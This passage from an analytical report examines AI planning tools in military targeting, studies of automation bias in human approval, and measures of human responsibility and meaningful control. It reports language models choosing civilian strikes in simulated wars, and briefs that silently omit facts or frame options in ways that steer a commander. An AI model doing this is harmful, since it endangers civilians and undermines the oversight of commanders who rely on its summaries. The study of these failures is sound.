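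The framing may also have come from a person. If the staff officer had asked for ways to destroy the bridge, she would have chosen the target and the model would only have supplied the means, as the tools did in DASH 2. The three plans could look identical in both cases even though the prompts differed, as with the order to stop the convoy.

### Tests of the models themselves

Researchers have also tested what language models choose without staff to correct them. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in an air war for 14 turns. Each turn, every country took three actions from a fixed list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. The war was set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, with everything else unchanged.

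Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as ports and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall counted the strikes of each kind. He also estimated the civilian deaths expected at each civilian and dual-use target by averaging the deaths from three historical attacks on similar places.

| | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
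|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Strikes on civilians varied little by region but greatly by model.

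Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns make 252 choices, so picking at random would produce 42 civilian strikes per simulation. Compared with that figure, these counts show that all three models avoided civilian targets most of the time, though not reliably. Drinkall acknowledges that he had no human players for comparison and that the list of actions, half of which were strikes, may have encouraged aggression. Whoever wrote the list also influenced the choice in the bridge example, but here a person wrote the list and the model took the commander's role of choosing from it.

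Little in the benchmark would have counted against the bridge plans. One of its dual-use targets is a bridge on a supply route, which has the lowest expected toll of all, at five deaths. The benchmark doesn't measure how many patients would fail to reach a hospital.

A model that knows the rules may not follow them. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o averaged 95.4 per cent, yet it attacked civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The questions make it clear that a legal rule is at stake, but a model drawing up a plan has to notice this unprompted.

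*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this to be the main source of legal violations. It gave nine models 136 anonymized scenarios from conflicts since 1945 and measured how often the recommended action complied with the legal constraints. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied 92 per cent of the time, and the weakest, a model small enough to run on a laptop, 31 per cent. Models that recognized more of the constraints also broke fewer of them. The models made worse decisions in cities than in open country, and most did worse still against a much stronger or weaker opponent. Three language models graded the answers using checklists from military lawyers. All three were also among the models tested, so small differences between the leading models mean little.

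*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to staff work. It covers mission analysis, the stage for which Bell's brigade used its models. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents that were incomplete and partly contradictory. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good brief. Twenty current models then wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words.

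The best model got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, briefs met 58 per cent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 per cent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when it had to infer a judgment that no document stated. The models did worst at anticipating what the commander would need to know and decide later. Giving them more time to reason made little difference.

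Six in ten failures left information out entirely. In one scenario, a document named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote only "willing regional partners". That phrase isn't false, so a commander reading it would have no reason to question it. The briefs also contained about four mistakes each, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

The 62 per cent score is uncertain. A language model graded the briefs, and its agreement with a panel of four military planners was only moderate, about the same as the planners' agreement with one another (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so a human headquarters might score higher or lower.

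All these simulations leave out the rest of the staff. In a headquarters, an intelligence officer might supply the seven names from memory, and a lawyer might ask about the hospital. Officers can also send a draft back with questions, which none of the tests allowed. But real documents are longer and messier than test packets, and a real enemy tries to mislead whoever reads them. The results are therefore better evidence of what kinds of mistakes to expect than of how often those mistakes would reach a commander. Omissions are the most worrying kind, because the officers best placed to notice them are those who have read the original documents, and the software is largely meant to save officers from having to read them.

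### The reply that human staffs frame choices too

Ohlund describes the software's job as that of any good staff officer, who must "package the options for the general". Commanders have long chosen from lists that other people wrote. A staff officer who favours one plan can present it between two bad ones, and a headquarters is not usually called autonomous because its officers do this. The bridge example would work just as well with a staff officer in place of the model.

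The DASH figures suggest that software could give commanders more workable options to choose from. If 48 per cent of human options are workable, and the options succeed or fail independently, there is a one-in-seven chance that none of the three a commander receives will work. With the best tool, the chance is negligible. The human planners were working under unusually bad conditions, but software's speed also helps in ordinary ones. A commander who dislikes all three bridge plans can ask the model for ten that leave the bridge standing and get them within a minute, while a tired staff might need the rest of the night. Bell's officers spent some of the time they saved on wargaming their own plans.

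Staff officers already influence which options a commander considers, which is a good reason not to call planning software an autonomous weapon. It is a weaker reason to treat a model like any other member of the staff. A commander who has worked with his operations officer for a year knows that she overrates air power and can allow for it. He doesn't have that familiarity with a model, and a software update can change its biases overnight. Staff officers also disagree with each other. The logistics officer may want a bridge intact for the advance while the lawyer worries about a hospital, and the commander hears some of this before he decides. If a model drafts the whole planning paper, its scoring can settle these conflicts without the commander hearing them.

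A tendency in a widely used model affects every headquarters that uses it, whereas one major's dislike of railway targets affects a single headquarters until her next posting. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model amounts to choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. The uniformity of a model also makes it easier to test than an officer, since an evaluator can run the same crisis thirty times and count the hospitals hit. However, such tests cover only the prompts and scenarios that the evaluator thought to try.

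A commander can take back much of the influence by setting the criteria himself before the model scores anything. In the bridge example, one more criterion would have ranked the cranes first. But to add it, he would have to know that the road over the bridge leads to the hospital. He would normally learn this from the mission analysis, which a model may also have written.

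## Experiments on people who approve machine recommendations

The Pentagon's directive and the UN characterization both count a person's approval as human intervention, whatever the person did before giving it. Researchers can test whether an approval works as a check. They give people decisions to make, show them a machine's advice, some of which is wrong, and count how often the advice changes their answers. Experiments have found both automation bias and the opposite failure, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to think it more reliable than one's own judgment.

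### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked 558 people to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images of possible targets, each for about two-thirds of a second. A symbol on each image marked the people there as enemy fighters or civilian allies. Participants then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

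The robot gave random opinions, disagreeing with participants half the time whether or not they were right. Participants did not learn during the task which answers were correct. At the start, the robot warned them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. The researchers also reminded them that errors could kill children.

| | Laboratory sample | Online sample |
|---|---|---|
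| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions on firing reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online sample, people who heard the robot disagree gave final answers that were less accurate than chance. When the robot agreed with their first answer, participants became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though it agreed or disagreed at random. A reviewer whose hunch happens to match a machine's target list could gain the same false confidence.

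It was not necessarily foolish to switch. Suppose a participant is right with probability *h*, the robot is right with probability *m*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the robot is right with probability

*m*(1 − *h*) / [*m*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)],

which is above one half whenever *m* is greater than *h*. Someone who was right 72 per cent of the time and believed the robot was right 80 per cent of the time should have switched, because the robot would then have been right in about 61 per cent of their disagreements. Online participants did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves, by 3.8 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. Their mistake was to assume that a machine with no known record was good at the job.

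The experiment is strong evidence that people will make this assumption, but weaker evidence that soldiers will. Holbrook and colleagues did not model the task on real target identification, and they concede that it was not particularly stressful. The symbol had also disappeared by the time the robot gave its advice, so participants could check it only against a memory they were already unsure of.

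### Friend or foe in ten seconds

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz also oversaw the directive's 2023 update. Participants had to use the taper of an aircraft's wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail to decide whether it belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of either ten or seven seconds.

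Participants received advice after most of their first answers and could then change them. The advice came from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", and the survey described the source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the advice matched the first answer, so it isn't directly comparable with the much higher reversal rates in the drone task. If the advice conflicted with the first answer about half the time, and hardly anyone changed an answer that matched the advice, people followed nearly half of the conflicting advice.

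Deference to AI rose and then fell with knowledge of AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge, experience and familiarity with AI into one index. People at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, those in the middle 25 per cent, and those at the top 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. People who were better at the task also switched less often. Those with perfect practice scores switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got every practice round wrong.

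For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were no older than 25. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. When the AI gave wrong advice, cadets changed their answer to match it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

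This result supports the view that human approval is a real safeguard, because the cadets could see the evidence and rarely followed bad advice. Their training may not be the reason, however. The cadets were much better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent right in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent. The estimates adjust for that difference, but the civilians took the survey three years earlier and came from nine countries, and the cadets were not assigned to West Point at random.

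Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice. This figure may overstate distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which the advice confirmed a cadet's first answer and left nothing to change. The analysis covers 516 rounds, close to the roughly 524 expected if every easier round with AI advice were counted (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, AI advice in four of the nine conditions). The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

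Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as well tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible in ordinary life, but in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, so it made cadets more receptive to bad advice as well as good.

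### Soldiers who distrust the machine

In the largest of the military experiments, participants distrusted the AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar who evidently worked on the same experiments, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, and that giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. He and his colleagues found no automation bias, though he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

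These findings and the accounts of Israeli officers who described approving Lavender's names in seconds could both be true, even though they seem to conflict. The experiment compared two sources of advice, so participants could be averse to the algorithm and still approve most of what it proposed. This would be the case if, for example, they approved 80 per cent of strikes recommended by human officers and 70 per cent of those recommended by software. Participants were also free to refuse, whereas the officer known as B. was following instructions.

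It is also unclear whether the additional information improved the decisions. According to the abstract, explanations led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But closing the gap between the two sources means approving relatively more of the strikes the machine recommended, which is an improvement only if those strikes were justified.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested another group of future officers, trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The trainees watched short films of a stranger approaching or walking past a soldier and had to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those that image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly affected the decisions of the first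 54 trainees. The researchers suspected that the films were too clear for the labels to matter, so they showed another 27 trainees darkened, blurred versions. The labels still made no significant difference.

The researchers conclude that labels have little influence when people are confident in what they see, but that confidence was sometimes misplaced. In one set of the clearer films, the estimated chance of a correct decision, based on a statistical model, was about 94 per cent when a stranger in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32 per cent when the stranger held an unusually shaped camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of those mistakes, yet the researchers' model showed no benefit from them. However, the samples were small. In the blurred version of the same films, replacing a wrong label with no label changed the estimated chance of a correct decision by about 18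 percentage points, and even that was not statistically significant, so the study cannot rule out a fairly large effect.

Researchers have also asked military personnel what they think of such systems. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) had officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rate their trust in hypothetical AI systems, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.68 when a system shared control with people and 0.59 when it was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 at the highest level of civilian deaths. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, participants doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none reported following its advice blindly.

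Such statements are weak evidence of how people act when they have to approve something. Few people would admit to following a machine blindly, and the participants in the drone task deferred to a robot even though it had warned them about itself.

### Doctors, and advice written in prose

Medical experiments can test experts doing their own job. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

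| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the evidence and had trained to read it, unlike the participants in the drone task. Even so, when the machine's rating was wrong, the most experienced group got more than half of their own ratings wrong.

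Studies of language models have found both harmful deference and a failure to benefit from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but made no difference to specialists. Biased lists removed much of the benefit, and further reasoning by the model did not restore it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model did well on its own.

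A language model's written explanations might expose a mistake or make it more convincing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that most research has measured whether the model's diagnosis is right and neglected how its explanation affects the physician. The clinical-reasoning review describes it as plausible that fluent prose conveys more confidence than the answer deserves, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

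None of the military experiments described here gave officers a language model's written case for a target. It is therefore still unknown whether the paragraph of reasons that Israel's language model could attach to a name would make officers more or less careful.

### What separates deference from distrust

The best explanation for the different results is that some people could check the advice and others could not. In the drone task, the symbol was no longer visible, and most people deferred to the advice. The cadets could still see the aircraft and resisted most wrong advice, and the Australian trainees relied on what they could see even when it misled them. The medical education review reports the same pattern in other research, with people deferring more as independent checking becomes harder. These studies differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the explanation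 is right, a commander who has only a model's summary of forty reports is in much the same position as the participants in the drone task.

Expertise in the task helps more than a little knowledge of AI. In the nine-country survey, people who were better at identifying aircraft deferred less to the machine, while those who knew a little about AI deferred more. The radiologists' experience reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but did not prevent it.

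Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people wrongly defer to automation more often when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram study probably increased deference in the same way. Better software therefore sends reviewers fewer mistakes but makes each one harder to catch.

High stakes seem to make people more cautious about killing, whether or not they distrust the machine. The Israeli participants were most averse to the software when many civilians were at risk. In the drone task, people were less willing to change a first judgment from civilian to hostile than from hostile to civilian. But most of them still deferred to random advice, despite the simulated deaths of children.

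The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate. In the nine-country survey, participants switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds could have both less time and a more heavily hidden aircraft. Participants in the drone task deferred even though they could deliberate over each image for as long as they liked, but extra time helps only if a person has some evidence to examine.

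### Approvals in everyday civilian use

Civilian AI agents also depend on their users' approval. An agent that writes software, for example, may ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Records of such requests could contain far more decisions than any experiment, but an approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing which requests deserved approval. If five of an agent's 100 requests are harmful, a user who approves 95 may have rejected all five of the harmful ones or none of them.

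Programmers' approvals also differ from a commander's because a programmer can often test a change immediately and undo it if it fails, while a strike cannot be undone. Approving first and checking afterwards may therefore be sensible for programmers, so a high approval rate among them would be weak evidence that officers approve targets carelessly.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in actual clinics that tested more directly whether people copy a machine's output. The researchers tried to tell which notes came from physicians whose patients had used the chatbot, and did little better than guessing. They also found no significant differences between the groups in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. However, these comparisons would not reveal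 a physician who accepted one wrong diagnosis in 200, and in targeting, a single error of that kind could lead to a strike on a school or clinic.

### Remedies and their costs

The experiments tested several possible remedies, though not always deliberately.

| Remedy | Measured result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | People in the drone task still reversed 58 to 67 per cent of the answers that the robot disputed | Everyone judged first, so there is no comparison group |
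| Warning that the machine can be wrong | The same reversals occurred despite the warning | Everyone received the warning |
| Making the machine less humanlike | Reversals fell from 67.9 to 65.1 per cent | The effect is small |
| Military education | Cadets followed 8.3 per cent of wrong advice, civilians 18.2 per cent | The groups differed in other ways, and the education takes years |
| More detailed information | The gap between approvals of human and machine recommendations disappeared | This does not show that people caught more mistakes |

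Having reviewers judge first is the most appealing of these, because it gives them an opinion to compare with the machine's. The drone task shows that this is not enough when reviewers are unsure of their first opinion. Participants who deferred to the machine had started with an average confidence of about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept their first judgment. A stronger version would make people deliberate for a set time before seeing the advice, or show them the advice only if they asked for it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest both, because prompting people to think analytically reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. They did not test either measure on decisions to use force.

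Judging a target before seeing the machine's recommendation also takes time. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per target, sixty files take ten hours, and the validation board had only one. The reviewer must also base that first judgment on something other than a summary by the model that made the recommendation.

A remedy can also do harm by making people reject good advice. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. One reviewer rejects 50 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones. A second reviewer, whose training has made him suspicious of everything, rejects half of all the recommendations, including 50 wrong ones and 450 right ones. An experiment that counted only the wrong recommendations rejected would score the two reviewers equally.

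How much those losses matter depends on the task. Rejecting a sound recommendation to bomb the ammunition depot might delay the strike by a day, while rejecting a sound warning about an incoming missile could kill the people in its path. A remedy that suits strike planning could therefore be dangerous in air defence.

### What a laboratory leaves out

The machine in an experiment has to be wrong often enough for researchers to study how people respond to its mistakes. In the drone task the advice was no better than chance, and in the mammogram study 30 per cent of the later suggestions were wrong. If only one recommendation in 100 were wrong, about 89 per cent of participants would finish 12 rounds without seeing a mistake (0.99¹² ≈ 0.89). Staff officers may spend weeks reviewing recommendations that are far more accurate than those in the experiments. If a good record makes people less watchful,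 the laboratory results could understate how often reviewers miss rare mistakes.

Most of these experiments also test one person alone, whereas an officer can ask a colleague, request another picture or send a file back. That could make a headquarters better at catching errors. But Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could also lead its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and they suggest studying this through experiments with whole teams.

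These military experiments also did not test whether people notice what a machine leaves out. The aircraft task could not test this, because it only measured whether people followed or rejected the advice they received. No participant in the experiments had to notice that a clinic was missing from a file, or that all three proposed plans destroyed the same bridge.

Fear could make people more or less likely to accept a machine's recommendation. An air-defence crew may believe that hesitation will kill them, a danger that laboratory volunteers don't face. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, a US warship, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 involving Patriot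 air-defence missiles, which killed three people. The automated systems had made errors, and established practice was to leave them on their automatic settings.

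## Measuring how much of a decision was the human's

Experiments can measure how often people reverse their decisions to follow a machine, as most participants in the drone task did, but that rate does not measure how much of a decision was theirs. Researchers in engineering, computer science and philosophy have proposed ways to measure the human share, meaning the part of a decision's outcome that depends on the person rather than on the machine's output. Their methods can give opposite answers about the same officer.

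### The uncertainty that a recommendation leaves

Suppose that an observer tries to guess whether a headquarters will strike a site. If the observer can always guess correctly from the machine's recommendation, the officer who approves the strikes does not seem to be adding anything. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, turn this idea into a formula for the human share:

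*H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the outcome and *Y* is the machine's output. *H* is Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain to happen has an entropy of 0. *H*(*Z*) is the observer's uncertainty about the outcome before seeing the machine's output, and *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

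Take a machine that recommends striking in half of all cases and an officer who departs from it 5 per cent of the time, whichever way it recommends. Half of the cases still end in a strike, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Once the observer knows the recommendation, the outcome is 95 per cent predictable, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

The officer's share is therefore about 0.29. Other rates of departure give these results:

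| How often the officer departs from the machine | Human share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 5 per cent | 0.29 |
| 20 per cent | 0.72 |
| 50 per cent | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

An officer who changes one decision in twenty has a share of 0.29, so the share is not the proportion of decisions she changed. It also does not measure how well she judged. An officer who ignores the machine and tosses a coin departs from it half the time and scores 1, while one who spends an hour on every file and agrees each time because the machine was right scores 0. An officer who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends also scores 0.

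Douer and Meyer could defend the careful officer's score of 0, because they set out to measure a person's *unique* contribution. If she never changes an outcome, the headquarters would have struck the same sites without her. That is useful to a designer deciding whether the job needs a person, but the score doesn't measure what she would have done if the machine had made a mistake. The formula also depends on the machine, the person and their surroundings behaving consistently over time. If a software update made the machine worse, the same officer might start to overrule it, and her score would rise although she was no more diligent.

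The choice of cases can affect the score even more than the officer's behaviour does. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of the 20-second check, that Israeli officers rejected 2 per cent of the people Lavender flagged. If an analyst has records only of flagged people, the machine's output is the same in every case, so knowing it removes no uncertainty about who was approved, and the officers score 1. If the records instead cover all 2.3 million residents, of whom Lavender flagged 37,000, and the officers added nobody to the list, the same decisions score about 0.02. The lower score is much closer to officer B.'s description of his role, but a military archive might well keep only the cases that the software showed to someone.

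Douer and Meyer applied their formula to a simulated weapon that classifies objects and leaves an operator to decide whether to attack. The operator and the machine each observe a different property of the object. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other things, the operator's share fell below 20 per cent, and it was close to zero when the machine was more than three times as good. When the two were equally good, the share was 40 to 60 per cent if both were accurate and 60 to 80 per cent if both were poor. The operator's share also rose when she and the machine's designers put very different values on mistakes, because she then had a reason to distrust even an accurate recommendation.

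These results assume a rational operator who knows exactly how reliable the machine is. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports a laboratory test in which the model could predict both people's behaviour and how responsible they felt, once it allowed for some systematic biases.

The simulation also gave the same share of the decision to an operator who must authorise each attack and to one who can only call it off. The Pentagon's directive puts those two arrangements in different categories, but this measure can show no difference between them. However, the model leaves out time, and an operator with three seconds to react is more likely to let an attack proceed than to start one.

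### The human share of a single decision

An inquiry into one strike cannot use the entropy formula, because a single outcome has no distribution. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for such cases. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable the person's choice was.

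In Douer and Meyer's example, one object in five is a real signal, and an alarm system classifies a particular object as a signal. Someone who knew only the system's output and its record would put the probability that the object is a signal at 72 per cent. The operator's own observation, taken alone, puts it at 1 per cent. The best combination of the two is 8 per cent, far closer to the operator's figure than to the system's. Douer and Meyer compare these distances and credit the operator with 79 per cent of the information. She rejects the alarm, but the object is a signal. Her decision was still reasonable because, given the penalties they assume for each kind of mistake, rejecting had a much higher expected value than accepting.

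This approach gives the careful officer more credit. If her own evidence and the machine's recommendation point to exactly the same probability, she scores 0.5 instead of 0. But the calculation assumes that she combined the evidence correctly. An officer who had strong evidence but never read it would get the same credit as one who had weighed it, unless an investigator established this.

The reasonableness score also changes with the units an analyst chooses for the payoffs, because it depends on the exponentials of the expected payoffs. In one of Douer and Meyer's close cases, the less attractive choice scores 78 per cent. If the analyst multiplied every payoff by ten, the same choice would score about 9 per cent. There is no natural unit for weighing the value of a destroyed depot against the lives of patients in a clinic, so the score could be very hard to defend in a real inquiry.

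### How many other things would have had to change

The computer science paper *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, approaches the same problem through causes instead of uncertainty. It gives each cause of an outcome a degree of responsibility of 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that cause to become decisive. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter's vote was decisive, so *k* is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other supporters would have had to switch before any one vote became decisive, so *k* is 5 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

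Suppose three independent reports identify the ammunition depot, and any one of them would have been enough to nominate it as a target. Each report scores 1/3, because it would have been decisive only if the other two had been different. But if one language model determined the content of all three reports, a different output from that model would have removed all three, so the model scores 1. A fourth report from the same model would look like further corroboration, but the model's score would still be 1.

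The method has an advantage over counting approvals or sources because it shows the common cause that made several safeguards depend on one summary. It can do this only if the analyst knows about that cause and includes it in the causal model.

The scores don't have to add up to 1, so they can't be read as shares of the decision. In the depot example, the model scores 1 and the three reports score 1/3 each, for a total of 2. People who can veto a strike also score highly. If the validation board, the commander and the aircrew could each have stopped the attack, each scores 1, however little they knew, and adding more signatures to the process would not lower anyone's score. B. would score 1 for a strike on any name he approved, because the strike would not have gone ahead if he had refused.

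One might object that another officer would have approved the name if B. had refused. B.'s score then depends on whether it is realistic to imagine that officer refusing too, which might not be clear from the strike's records. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar problem, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock hits it first. Suzy scores 1 if the analyst is willing to consider a case in which Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if the analyst rules that case out because Billy never misses. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition that accounts for what is normal or typical, but someone still has to decide what is normal in a headquarters at war.

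Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from *blame*, which depends on what a person believed before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live ammunition, but none of them knows which. The man who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each thought his shot had a one in ten chance of killing. Now suppose a commander's approval leads to a strike on a clinic that a model had described as a depot. His degree of responsibility is 1. If he thought there was a 2 per cent chance that the building was a clinic, his degree of blame is 0.02. If he should have read the original reports, and they would have raised that chance to 90 per cent, his degree of blame is 0.9.

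Chockler and Halpern accept that lawyers would argue over which state of knowledge to use. That argument would be central to any inquiry into a strike like the one on the Minab school, where people had recorded the correct information but the planners apparently did not use it.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) applies causal models of this kind to people working with AI, using two sorts of counterfactual. With an interventional counterfactual, an investigator changes a single step, such as the officer's approval, and traces the consequences. With a backtracking one, the investigator considers what earlier conditions would have led the officer to decide differently. Backtracking is more useful in cases of rubber-stamping, because the investigator may find that nothing in the file could have led her to refuse.

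### Responsiveness to reasons, and someone who answers for the result

Philosophers have objected to judging control by causal influence. A person can influence a process without understanding it, like an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) therefore set out two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control, both adapted from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility.

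Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts across a range of circumstances. The example given is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

A headquarters could test a language model for this failure. In the bridge example, the model scored five plans without accounting for the town's access to its hospital. Staff could run the model again with one fact changed, so that the only road to the hospital no longer crosses the bridge. If the ranking stayed the same, the model was not responding to a reason the commander would have cared about. The test requires the original documents, the original prompt and the same version of the model.

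The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to meet two requirements. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others can justifiably hold him or her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both. Programmers know a machine's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon came close to this arrangement, since the company could not see the military's prompts and the commanders who answered for the strikes may have known much less than Anthropic about how Claude fails.

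These conditions give more sensible results than the entropy formula did for the two officers. The careful officer who always agrees with the machine can be in control, since both would have responded if the facts had been different. Deciding by coin toss fails the tracking condition because a coin does not respond to reasons, but the officer who chose to toss it knows what she is relying on and cannot blame the coin for the result.

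The relevant reasons need not be the operator's, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that a system can be under meaningful human control while its users do wrong. If senior Israeli commanders understood Lavender's error rate, accepted it and chose the threshold, the system may have been under their control even if B. contributed nothing. An army could therefore meet the conditions for meaningful human control without anyone examining the case against a particular man.

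Roorda claims that following NATO's targeting procedures is enough to keep an autonomous weapon under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a commander can exercise control from a distance and in advance. But they doubt that procedures guarantee it, because the commander would have to understand the weapon's accuracy, its behaviour around civilians, its vulnerability to tampering and the training of its operators, among other things. With a general-purpose model, the commander would also have to understand how its reliability varies with the prompt.

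Recent work has tried to make the idea fit modern systems. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) would replace "control" with "command", because a chain of human decisions precedes the deployment of any weapon. That would draw attention to whoever set Lavender's threshold, but it could make an empty approval at the end of the chain easier to overlook. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had clearly identifiable systems in mind, such as a drone or a tank. A headquarters model that draws on dozens of databases does not have such clear boundaries.

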